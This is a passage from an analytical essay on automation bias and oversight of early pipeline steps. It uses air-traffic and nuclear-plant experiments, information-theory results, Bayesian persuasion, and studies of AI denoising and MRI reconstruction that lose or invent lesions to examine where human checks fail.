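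A wrong command display did more damage than a wrong status display, particularly in unfamiliar icing conditions. This is good evidence for the position rule, since both displays served the same decision at the same stakes. But a wrong status display was still worse than no display, so the experiment supports different levels of oversight but gives no reason to leave the earlier aid untested. A status display is also a judging system, because it states a conclusion about the icing. The experiment is therefore closer to comparing a diagnosis with a treatment recommendation than to comparing a cleaned-up signal with a diagnosis.

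Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar difference in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen participants matched military units to targets using four aids, one that organised information and three that recommended decisions. The team also varied how often the aids were right. At the higher reliability, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. At the lower reliability, both kinds of aid hurt performance.

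If designers cannot guarantee reliable recommendations, Rovira and colleagues advise them to give users information, or tools for inspecting the raw data. For a denoiser, that would mean keeping the original scan available to the radiologist.

More recent experiments make the advantage of early-stage aids look less certain. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 people directed simulated air traffic. Half had an early-stage aid that highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths but left them to work out which pairs would come too close. The other half had a late-stage aid that prevented conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both aids missed the same six of 30 conflicts without warning.

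The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they caught. Those with the late-stage aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the ones they caught, and those with highlighting raised more false alarms. A twelve-second delay can matter a lot when two aircraft are in conflict, but it would hardly matter in a benefits office, where the number of errors caught would be the more useful comparison.

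Another air traffic experiment at the University of Western Australia found the opposite of what a position rule predicts. It used similar aids with 192 participants, but the automation failed only once. The share of participants who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher when highlighting failed than when automatic conflict resolution failed. The researchers think participants relied on the highlighting to direct their attention, so they didn't look at a pair of aircraft it had left unmarked.

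Some participants in that experiment had both aids. When only the resolution aid failed, they noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had that aid alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. When both aids failed, their miss rate was 15 points higher than with the resolution aid alone. The highlighting thus helped people notice the later failure when it was correct, but made that failure harder to notice when it was also wrong. An early error can therefore lower $c$ in the formula for $H$, so $c$ is not a fixed property of the people further down the chain.

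The results of the two experiments may differ because people who see six failures come to expect more. If so, the experiment with a single failure is the better guide to systems that rarely err, as is usual for commercial denoisers and transcription tools. High reliability can also make a decline harder to notice. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, 60 participants worked with aids that started at 75% or 90% reliability, which then stayed the same or dropped by 5% or 10% without warning. Participants reported small drops less often when the aid had started at 90%.

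### Information and recommendations in newer systems

Supplying information instead of a recommendation also has drawbacks. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, distinguished the effects of the two in a simulation of managing uncrewed vehicles. Participants decided faster and more accurately when they had recommendations. The team had predicted that additional information would help most without a recommendation, but it improved decisions only when participants also had one. Participants did seem to study the information more closely when they had no recommendation.

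These results are compatible with automation bias. If an aid is usually right, people who always follow it will be accurate on average but will repeat its mistakes. A regulator who cares about rare, serious errors needs the results for cases where the aid was wrong.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) measured over-reliance, defined as accepting wrong AI output, among tutors and people recruited online who made decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's label, over-reliance averaged 66% among tutors and 75.5% among the online group. Written AI reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting within the text had no significant effect. This supports the idea that an argued conclusion is more persuasive than a pointer to evidence. However, the highlighting seems to have accompanied the AI's label, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people see only misleading highlights.

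*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a proposal called evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to the user. The same paper reports a problem with relying on people to check. In earlier research on language models that linked to their sources, participants opened at least one link only 22–28% of the time. If an error can be found only by reading the source, and people open a source only about a quarter of the time, $c$ can't be much above a quarter.

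*Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, sorts remedies for over-reliance into two broad groups. Some encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand how reliable the system is. Remedies of the first kind depend on sound evidence. An official who ignores every recommendation and weighs the summary of an asylum claim line by line will still miss a threat that the summary left out.

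### The dispute over complex work

Radiologists, judges and asylum officers are trained people doing complicated work, whereas most of the participants in the meta-analysis were students. Jamieson and Skraaning note that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and these give the lumberjack effect little support. One, with military personnel who were not experts in the task, found worse routine performance with more automation. Another found no effect on routine performance or awareness. A third, with air traffic controllers, found no effect on any of the six measures. The fourth, Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, showed the expected benefit when the automation worked. Of the four, only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a breakdown.

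The first experiment had only six participants, so small samples could explain some of these null results. Still, nobody can infer from a few hours of student work how a radiologist with twenty years of practice will respond to a bad image or a wrong mark.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the model by having licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the reverse of the prediction. The researchers found neither the expected reduction in workload nor worse performance when something failed.

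Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The failure was a faulty valve in the plant, while the automated procedure system kept working. The awareness test asked which measurements were important, not what their current values were. The crews did report feeling more out of the loop with more automation. There were only eight crews. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during a failure.

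The objection about the awareness test is strong, because an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The small number of crews also makes it hard to conclude that failure performance was unaffected. But these objections only weaken one piece of counter-evidence and add no positive evidence about experts. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and call the model's relevance there an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

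Even in simple laboratory tasks, the harm from automation does not always begin between analysis and action selection. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) varied whether a person or a computer monitored the task, generated options, selected one and carried it out. The thirty participants had higher awareness and lower workload when the computer selected the option. They recovered less well after a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions. A rule based on this experiment would require the closest oversight at implementation, one stage later than Onnasch and colleagues suggest.

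The two sides also disagree about what counts as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and use aviation accidents and incidents to show what the narrow definition leaves out. One example is the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 near Amsterdam. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was already at ground level, so the autothrottle cut engine power during the approach, as it was designed to do when an aircraft is about to touch down.

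## How an early step can settle a later decision

The autothrottle on Flight 1951 worked correctly but helped cause the crash because the altitude it acted on was wrong. An early step in a decision chain can likewise settle the outcome without stating any conclusion about the case, either by losing information that later steps need or by selecting which information reaches them. In both cases, the outcome can be wrong even if everyone further down the chain reasons well from the information they have.

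### Information that later steps cannot recover

Let $X$ be the truth about a patient's liver, $Y$ the raw scan and $Z$ the denoised image. If the software makes $Z$ from $Y$ alone, the three form a chain, $X \to Y \to Z$, in which the denoised image depends on the patient only through the raw scan. Mutual information measures how much one of these reduces uncertainty about another. In bits,

$$I(X;Z)=\sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}.$$

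The value is zero if $Z$ is unrelated to $X$. It is one bit if $Z$ answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. The data processing inequality states that for any such chain,

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y).$$

In words, processing can preserve or lose the information that a scan contains about the patient, but it can't add any.

Suppose 50 of 100 patients have a single lesion, the raw scans show every lesion clearly, and the denoiser erases 10% of them. Denoising then reduces the information each image carries about whether the patient has a lesion from one bit to about 0.76 bits. Of the denoised images, 45 show a lesion and 55 look clean, but five of the clean ones belong to patients who have a lesion. No radiologist or detection program can tell those five from the other 50, so no later reader who relies on these images can reliably find more than 90% of the lesions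 without false alarms. Catching every lesion would require treating all 55 clean images as suspicious, which would mean 50 false alarms.

Losses also build up along a chain. If three steps in a row each lose 10% of the lesions that reach them, about 73% are left. An extra step can introduce errors as well as catch them, but the formula for expected harm, $H$, included only the catching. In a model on the blog Overcoming Bias, people pass a claim along a reporting chain, such as from researcher to referee to editor to reporter, and noise grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

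The inequality doesn't apply if the software uses other evidence about the same patient. A program that combined the CT scan with last month's MRI could produce an image with more information than the CT scan had. The denoiser's training data, however, contains no facts about this patient's liver. It only lets the denoiser fill a gap with something plausible, based on what livers usually look like.

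### Blackwell's ordering

Mutual information counts bits regardless of what they are for, so a bit about a harmless cyst counts as much as a bit about a tumour. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about the value of information for decisions.

Describe each source of information by a matrix that gives the probability of every output for every possible truth. Source $A$ is at least as informative as source $B$ if

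$$B = AM,$$

where $M$ is a matrix of probabilities whose rows each add up to one. This means that someone could produce $B$'s output from $A$'s output, perhaps with some added randomness, without looking at the truth. Statisticians call this garbling. In the example, the raw scan always distinguishes a lesion from no lesion, and the denoiser garbles it with

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

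In the top row, a visible lesion stays visible with probability 0.9 and disappears with probability 0.1. In the bottom row, a clean scan stays clean.

Blackwell showed that $B$ is a garbling of $A$ exactly when every rational decision-maker, whatever their options and goals, can expect to do at least as well with $A$ as with $B$. An ideal reader would therefore never expect to do better with the denoised image alone than with the raw scan.

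The ordering is only partial, since for many pairs of sources neither is a garbling of the other. One denoiser might preserve small lesions and blur the edges of blood vessels, while another does the reverse. An oncologist counting metastases would prefer the first, and a surgeon deciding where to cut might prefer the second. Which denoiser is better therefore depends on what the image is for. This supports the complaint that early systems are hard to test for every use, but it also means a general measure of image quality can't replace those tests.

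### Why a cleaned input can still help

Both theorems assume a reader who extracts everything the input contains. Real readers miss some of it, so a cleaned input can help them even though it contains less information. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, analysed how this works for a computer classifier.

Their classifier sorts signals into two classes. Each signal is a list of $d$ numbers, scattered around the average for its class. The classifier doesn't know the two averages, so it estimates them from $N$ labelled examples of each class and assigns a new signal to the nearer one. Its probability of error is approximately

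$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{N}\left(1+\frac{d}{2S}\right)+\frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right),$$

where $S$ measures how well separated the classes are and $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The processing step shortens each signal from $d$ numbers to $k$ and keeps the averages equally far apart. The error after processing follows the same formula with $k$ in place of $d$.

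For $S=4$, signals of 10,000 numbers and 100 examples of each class, the formula gives an error rate of about 29%. If processing first cuts each signal to 1,000 numbers, the error rate falls to about 9%. With unlimited examples, the error rate would be 2.3% either way. Turgeman and Tirer prove that when the two classes have the same number of examples, this kind of processing lowers the approximate error for any finite number of examples.

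The improvement depends on discarding only variation unrelated to the classes. In this model, software can learn what to keep from unlabelled data because the difference between the classes is the largest source of variation. A small metastasis is unlikely to be the largest source of variation among liver scans, since most of it comes from anatomy and noise. A denoiser that learns from scans in general therefore has no comparable guarantee of preserving the lesion.

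Turgeman and Tirer also mention a simpler benefit. A classifier does better when processing makes new inputs resemble the ones it was trained on. Similarly, a radiologist who has spent years reading smooth images may read a grainy one better after it has been smoothed.

People also have limited time. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who held that most of the cost of information falls on whoever receives it. Simon used to suggest that friends work out what a newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. *Information and Attention* quotes the design rule Simon drew from this. He held that a system saves an organisation's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out, so a designer should begin by asking "how much information it will allow to be withheld".

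Suppose an asylum officer has time to read 40 pages of a 200-page file, and one page, which could be anywhere, contains a decisive fact. The officer has a 20% chance of finding it. Reading a five-page summary that keeps such facts 80% of the time would raise that chance to 80%. If the file were only 40 pages long, the officer could read all of it, and relying on the summary instead would add a 20% chance of missing the fact. In this simple case, the summary helps if the share of important facts it keeps is larger than the share of the file the officer would otherwise read.

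The comparison leaves out one advantage of the file. An officer who has read 40 of its 200 pages knows that 160 remain and can ask for more time, while one who has read the whole summary may believe that the job is done.

### The prosecutor and the judge

An early step can also steer a decision when everything it reports is true. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants just verdicts. Both start from a 30% probability that a defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly and in full.

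Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation she convicts 30. The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and also flags each innocent one with probability $3/7$. It flags 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. By Bayes' rule,

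$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.3\times 1+0.7\times\frac{3}{7}}=\frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.5.$$

That is just enough, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows that only 30 defendants are guilty, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her reasoning contains no error. For each flagged defendant, a conviction is as likely to be just as an acquittal, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. (If she didn't, the prosecutor could flag very slightly fewer innocent people and get almost the same result.)

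This investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. She reaches the right verdict for the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones who were not flagged, which is 70 out of 100. She would also have been right 70 times if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

Bayes' rule does limit the prosecutor. The judge's beliefs after the investigation must average to her starting belief, as they do here, since $0.4\times 0+0.6\times 0.5=0.3$. If the judge starts from a probability $p$ and convicts at a higher threshold $t$, the prosecutor can obtain a conviction rate of at most $p/t$, so a stricter judge is harder to influence. Robertson considers a loss-averse judge, who minds convicting an innocent person more than she values a just verdict. If she minds it twice as much, her threshold rises to 0.75 and the maximum conviction rate falls from 60% to 40%.

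The prosecutor has so much room because the judge's decision has a threshold. Suppose the judge instead imposed a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt. Her beliefs would still average 0.3, so the average fine would be 30% of the maximum whatever investigation the prosecutor chose. Many decisions do have a threshold, however, such as whether a benefits office grants a claim or whether a surgeon operates.

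Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a bare recommendation that the receiver always follows can achieve anything the sender could achieve by choosing what information to provide. In the example, the prosecutor could hand over test results or just announce "convict" in the same 60 cases, and the verdicts would be identical. A rational reader who knows the rule will therefore reach the same decision whether the early step supplies evidence or advice. Any reason to treat the two differently must come from how real people respond to them, as in the experiments on automation bias, or from how easily people can check them.

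### Steps without an aim and rules that nobody knows

The prosecutor's result depends on having an aim, because the investigation has to produce exactly the errors that push the judge over the threshold. A denoiser that cleans up a scan for a radiologist has no such aim. Steps like this won't usually produce exactly the errors needed to change a decision, but their errors can still favour one side.

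Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a summary of the evidence gives the judge the right impression of each defendant, guilty or innocent, with the same probability. If that probability is 80%, 38 defendants look guilty and 24 of them are. The judge sees a 63% chance that each of the 38 is guilty, so she convicts them. If the probability drops to 65%, 44 defendants look guilty, but she sees only a 44% chance that each of them is, so she convicts nobody, just as she would with no evidence. In a criminal court, these random errors protect the innocent along with the guilty. Where an applicant has to prove a claim for asylum or benefits, they would lead to refusals.

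The judge in the original example also knows exactly how the investigation works, which few readers of AI output do. Suppose the prosecutor flags 50 of the 70 innocent defendants, and the judge still thinks the number is 30:

| Investigation (all but the first flag every guilty defendant) | Innocent people flagged, of 70 | True chance that a flagged person is guilty | Convictions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
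| None | 0 | No flags | 0 |
| Perfect | 0 | 100% | 30 |
| Best for the prosecutor, known to the judge | 30 | 50% | 60 |
| Flags too many, known to the judge | 50 | 37.5% | 0 |
| Flags too many, unknown to the judge | 50 | 37.5% | 80 |

A judge who knew the rule would ignore the flags. A judge who doesn't know it convicts 50 innocent people and is now right only half the time, which is worse than having no evidence. She couldn't detect the problem from any single case, but she might from the total, because she would see 80 flags per 100 defendants when she expected 60. Someone who monitors many cases can therefore notice such an error, provided they know what rate to expect.

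Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or hide a result. Software often satisfies this assumption, because a program applies the same rule to every case until someone changes it. They also show that the outcomes stay the same if the prosecutor may withhold results but can't falsify them. The judge knows which investigation took place, so she can treat silence as bad news for the prosecution. Officials who read a summary can't draw that inference unless they know there was something to leave out.

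*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a reader who knows the official rule but can't tell whether a particular report followed it. In its example, a firm has to decide how much to invest, based on reports from a central bank that sometimes follows its announced rule and sometimes releases whatever message a political leader wants. In the courtroom, suppose the investigation is perfect in half the cases and the prosecutor flags every defendant in the other half. Then 30 guilty and 35 innocent people are flagged. Each flagged person is 46% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts none of them. She can't use the perfect reports because she can't tell which ones they are. Users of a summariser are in a similar position if its developer changes its rule without telling them.

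### Uncertainty absorption

In the CT chain, the treatment team usually works from the radiologist's report. The radiologist may have hesitated over a faint shadow but written "no new lesions", and the surgeon plans on that basis. March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, call this uncertainty absorption. It happens when someone draws inferences from evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence.

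People who receive a report's inferences can check whether the report is consistent with itself and with other reports, but otherwise they mostly have to trust whoever wrote it. Influence over the decision therefore shifts to the person who drew the inferences, whatever their formal rank. A junior analyst who reduces ten conflicting estimates to one figure may affect a budget more than the director who signs it.

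A company valuation model, for example, needs a forecast of cash flows and a discount rate, which both depend on oil prices, inflation, tax policy and much else. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* cites research by Svetlova, who found that these underlying factors appear nowhere in the model and that each investor weighs them differently. Practitioners know that the models handle uncertainty imperfectly, so they treat the results with caution. Readers can do the same only if they know that a result is an inference and have some idea of how weak it might be. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* points out that decision-makers who aren't told how strong the evidence is have to guess. Some experts still leave the uncertainty out because they feel that stating it would suggest more precision than they have.

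Systems at any stage can absorb uncertainty, and judging systems absorb a lot of it. A credit score absorbs the uncertainty in a whole payment history, but a lender who sees the score knows it is a conclusion. The denoiser also infers something, namely what the liver would look like without the noise, but it presents the result as a picture, which looks like evidence to a radiologist.

A person who absorbs uncertainty can at least answer questions about it. The surgeon can phone the radiologist and ask about the shadow, but nobody can tell how uncertain the denoiser's output is for a group of pixels unless its designers made it report a measure of uncertainty.

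### The asymmetry in checking

When a detector marks a spot on the liver, the radiologist can look at the same part of the image and disagree. When a denoiser changes that part of the image, the radiologist sees only the result, which has replaced the evidence needed for comparison. The later checks in the formula for $H$ therefore work worst on the errors that early systems make, which is probably the best argument against giving those systems less oversight.

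The asymmetry disappears if the organisation keeps the original and someone consults it. Keeping the original is easier than getting people to consult it, because an error they can't see gives them no reason to open it, and people seldom open linked sources anyway. Staff can instead compare randomly chosen cases with their originals on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone suspects an error. This takes far less time than checking every original. It will miss most individual errors but can reveal a recurring fault.

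Sometimes another person knows what the original contained. An asylum seeker who reads the summary of her own interview will notice that the threat against her is missing, even if the officer can't. Showing her the summary before the decision would be an easy check, but someone has to tell her that it exists. Patients can't check a scan this way because they don't know what it showed.

Other early steps remove no information. Software that sorts the pages of a visa file into folders leaves every page available, and the officer can find a misfiled one by looking through the other folders. Search ranking also keeps every document, but only someone who reads as far as the tenth page of results will see the documents listed there.

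Some judgments are as hard to check as any transformed input. The lenders in the SCHUFA case received a score and generally could not see the calculation behind it. A treatment team may read the radiologist's report and never open the images. In both cases a conclusion has replaced the evidence, just as a denoised image replaces a raw scan. For checking, it therefore matters more whether an output accompanies the evidence or replaces it than whether the output states a conclusion. Systems that transform inputs replace the evidence more often, but systems that state conclusions sometimes do too.

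An archive also doesn't help if the evidence was never produced. A hospital that scans a patient at a low dose has no standard-dose image to go back to. Similarly, if the prosecutor chooses not to run a forensic test, the judge has no results to review.

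## Denoising and reconstruction in medical imaging

Hospitals use AI denoising and reconstruction mainly so they can measure less. A CT scanner can use a lower dose of X-rays if software removes the extra noise, and an MRI scanner can finish sooner if software fills in the measurements it skipped. The radiologist then sees an image that combines the patient's own data with patterns the software learned from other people's scans.

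### How a network fills in an image

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across the body, and a computer converts them into a picture. Each measurement takes time, so an accelerated scan skips most of them. At 4-fold acceleration, the scanner records about a quarter. Leaving out some details of the hardware, the measurements $y$ are

$$y = Ax + \text{noise},$$

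where $x$ is the true image and $A$ converts it into frequencies and drops the ones that the scanner skips.

Many images fit the same measurements. If a pattern $v$ consists only of skipped frequencies, then $Av=0$, so the scanner would record the same thing for $x$ and $x+v$. Software needs another criterion to choose between them. The main older method, compressed sensing, assumes that a few simple wave patterns can describe a real image. It searches for an image that fits the measurements and needs few of those patterns.

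A neural network learns from examples instead. Developers take complete scans, delete some of the measurements and adjust the network $f$ until its outputs come close to the complete images. According to Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, they typically minimise

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert x_j-f(y_j)\rVert^2.$$

This is the squared difference in brightness between the true image and the network's output, summed over all pixels and averaged over $N$ training examples. Developers train CT denoisers in much the same way, on pairs of noisier and cleaner images. *Evaluating the impact of deep learning‐based image denoising on low‐dose CT* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) compares seven of these denoisers, six of which use squared error for all or part of their training objective.

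Squared error works against rare findings when the measurements are ambiguous. Suppose 100 patients have measurements that look alike at one spot in the liver, and two of them have a lesion there that differs from its surroundings by one unit of brightness. If the network shows a difference of $z$ units at that spot, its average squared error there is

$$0.02(1-z)^2+0.98z^2.$$

The minimum is at $z=0.02$, so the best network by this measure shows the lesion at 2% of its real contrast, which is too faint for anyone to see. A generative network produces one plausible image instead of an average, so its image would stay sharp, but it could show a lesion in a patient who has none.

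### Why error scores miss a lost lesion

Researchers often score the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises as the mean squared error (MSE) falls. In decibels,

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where $M$ is the maximum brightness. The MSE is an average over the whole scan, so a small lesion has almost no effect on it. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculated what happens if software erases a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, equivalent to a cube with sides of less than 5 mm. PSNR falls by about 0.03 decibels, which corresponds to a rise of only 0.7% in the MSE. For scans with solid lung nodules, the seven CT denoisers raised PSNR by roughly 5 to 7 decibels. A denoiser could therefore lose a small lesion and still score far better than the noisy scan it started from.

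Squared error is the same whether a reconstruction adds a false lesion or erases a real one of equal size and contrast, because squaring removes the sign of the error. Checking the image against the patient's own measurements won't reveal the mistake if it lies only in frequencies the scan skipped, because the measurements fit the image with or without the lesion.

These calculations concern what the scores can detect. Mai and colleagues state that they did not estimate how often software in hospitals erases a lesion.

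### Task, opinion and number

*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to assess a medical image. All five authors work at the FDA, but the paper gives their own views, not the agency's policy.

| Assessment | What it measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Task-based | How well people or programs do a specific job with the image, such as finding lesions | Slow and expensive, and the result may not apply to other jobs |
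| Subjective | How good the image looks to radiologists, often on a scale from 1 to 5 | Radiologists use the scale differently, and a good rating answers no diagnostic question |
| Numerical | Noise, or similarity to a reference image | A good score may not mean an accurate diagnosis |

Delfino and colleagues added a simulated lesion to a brain scan from fastMRI, a public collection of raw MRI data, and reconstructed the scan at 4-fold and 8-fold acceleration with a conventional method and with a neural network. The lesion was visible with both methods at 4-fold acceleration and with neither at 8-fold. The conventional 8-fold image was obviously poor, so a radiologist would probably have read it with caution or asked for another scan, but the network's 8-fold image looked good enough for diagnosis.

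The numerical score was also misleading, because the network's 8-fold image, without the lesion, had a lower error than the conventional 4-fold image that still showed it. Only a task-based test would have found the problem.

In this example the network did no worse than the conventional method at preserving the lesion, but it removed the visible sign that the scan had too little data. The sharper picture contained no extra information about the patient, as the data processing inequality implies.

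Radiologists' ratings are also a weak measure because radiologists often disagree about quality. Mai and colleagues report that their agreement in a 2020 fastMRI competition was 0.457 and 0.386, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Their review also found that only 18 of 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction recorded both a numerical score and a reader assessment on the same data. Studies of generative networks mentioned invented detail relatively often (39%) but seldom reported using readers (11.3%). These percentages are minimums because the reviewers took them from titles, abstracts and index terms, but they suggest that researchers rarely check whether a better score leads to better reading.

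### Small liver lesions at lower doses

The same disagreement has appeared with real patients. In *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*, Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022) scanned 51 people with colorectal cancer twice in the same breath hold. One scan used the standard dose and a conventional reconstruction, while the other used 65% less radiation and an AI reconstruction. Three radiologists gave the reduced-dose AI images an average quality score of 3.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the standard-dose images. Metastases also stood out better from the noise in the AI images.

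The patients had 161 liver lesions, of which 127 were metastases and 34 were benign. Readers found 159 of them on the standard-dose images but only 136 on the reduced-dose AI images. The difference was significant only for lesions of 5 mm or less, where the count fell from 63 of 65 to 47 of 65. Readers also classified fewer lesions correctly on the AI images, 67% compared with 80% on the standard-dose images. They reported less confidence about individual lesions on the AI images, so they may have noticed some of the loss even though they preferred those images.

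Jensen and colleagues changed the dose and the reconstruction method together, so their experiment cannot show which of the two caused the missed lesions. The liver study by Njølstad and colleagues varied them separately. Of 233 lesions no larger than 10 mm, at least one of its two readers found:

| Radiation dose | Older iterative method | AI denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 185 (79%) | 184 (79%) |
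| 54% of standard | 130 (56%) | 128 (55%) |
| 36% of standard | 102 (44%) | 105 (45%) |

Cutting the dose to about a third meant that 83 fewer lesions were detected with the older method and 79 fewer with the AI denoiser, so the choice of software made almost no difference. In an earlier experiment without AI reconstruction, Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues (2019) also found worse detection at a reduced dose, as reported in *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT*.

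The lower dose therefore probably explains most of what Jensen and colleagues saw in 2022. The denoiser is used at a low dose to compensate for the missing radiation, and it failed to do so. Someone at the hospital could see the smooth images and wrongly conclude that the lower dose is enough. Radiology Business headlined its report on the 2022 study *Deep learning decreases CT radiation dose by 65%*, although the article also quoted Jensen's warning about small, low-contrast lesions.

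Kanan, Pereira and colleagues (2024) reported a more favourable result in *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*. The effect probably depends on the scanner, the software and the reconstruction method being replaced, so generalising from any one liver study to all denoisers is risky.

### An invented hip defect and the dispute over instability

Reconstruction software can erase a lesion and leave a clean-looking image, but it can also add signs of disease that the patient does not have. Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, describe a 30-year-old man with hip pain who had two MRI series in one session. The conventional series took 3 minutes 3 seconds and showed an intact joint. The accelerated series, which used the commercial Siemens product Deep Resolve Boost, took a minute less and showed cartilage separating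 from the bone and a diffuse defect on the head of the femur.

A radiologist who sees a strange mark on one image can check whether it continues on the next. The false findings continued through at least 11 consecutive images, so that check would have made the error more convincing.

Bosbach and colleagues treated the conventional series as correct, but no surgeon looked inside the joint to confirm it. The two series also differed in resolution and in how many measurements the scanner averaged. One case can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that a product on sale can produce a convincing false finding.

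Larger comparisons are less alarming. In 2025, *Deep learning-based acceleration of high-resolution compressed sense MR imaging of the hip* reported that two readers noted slightly more lesions on AI images than on standard-resolution ones, and with greater confidence, but the overall number of defects did not differ significantly. Without surgery or another reference to check against, the extra lesions could be real or created by the AI.

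The worry about invented and missing detail became prominent with Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, whose final version appeared in 2020. They tested six networks for MRI and CT in three ways:

1. They searched for tiny changes to a scan that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible. Some changes too small to see produced serious artefacts that looked like anatomy.
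2. They added small details, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT". One CT network lost all of them, while one MRI network preserved them well, although it had never trained on such symbols.
3. They gave networks more measurements than the networks had trained on. Three of the networks then produced worse images.

Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods" and found that compressed sensing withstood the same tiny changes. But the CT network that lost every symbol had been trained only on pictures of ellipses, so its failure may reflect its training data more than a general weakness of networks.

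Darestani and colleagues objected to the comparison with compressed sensing because Antun and colleagues had designed each tiny change to defeat a particular network, so it was unsurprising that an older method withstood it. Using ten knee images, Darestani and colleagues designed separate changes against each method and found that compressed sensing was vulnerable to changes aimed at it. Old and new methods also lost similar amounts of accuracy on scans from a different source, and networks recovered small, clinically relevant details better. The 2024 review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* likewise finds no conclusive evidence that networks are more sensitive than older methods to worst-case changes.

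These experiments tamper with scans deliberately, which nobody does in a hospital, but a moving patient or a faulty receiver coil can also disturb the measurements. Antun and colleagues acknowledged that large statistical tests might show such artefacts to be rare in practice. The reply by Darestani and colleagues is convincing on accuracy, because a hospital that rejects AI reconstruction will use an older method with errors of its own. It answers the concern about silent errors less well, because the older method in the FDA authors' example at least produced a visibly poor image.

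Researchers are trying to detect these errors automatically. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) proposes algorithms for assessing whether a given network's reconstructions can be trusted, and tests them on accelerated MRI. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) deliberately produces false details to give other researchers examples for developing detection methods. It reproduces two earlier cases, one in which software added a fold to an image of a brain and one in which it removed signs of a torn meniscus, a cartilage pad in the knee.

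### Lower doses and shorter scans

Banning or delaying these tools would also do harm, because their benefits are large. A low-dose CT scan for lung cancer screening exposes a person to about 1.5–2.0 millisieverts of radiation. An ultra-low-dose scan reduces that to 0.13–0.44 millisieverts, but the images are so noisy that they need good reconstruction. Screening programmes scan many healthy people repeatedly, so reducing each dose matters more in screening than for a patient who already has metastatic cancer. A denoiser that is a good choice for lung screening could be a bad one for finding 5 mm liver metastases, even at the same dose.

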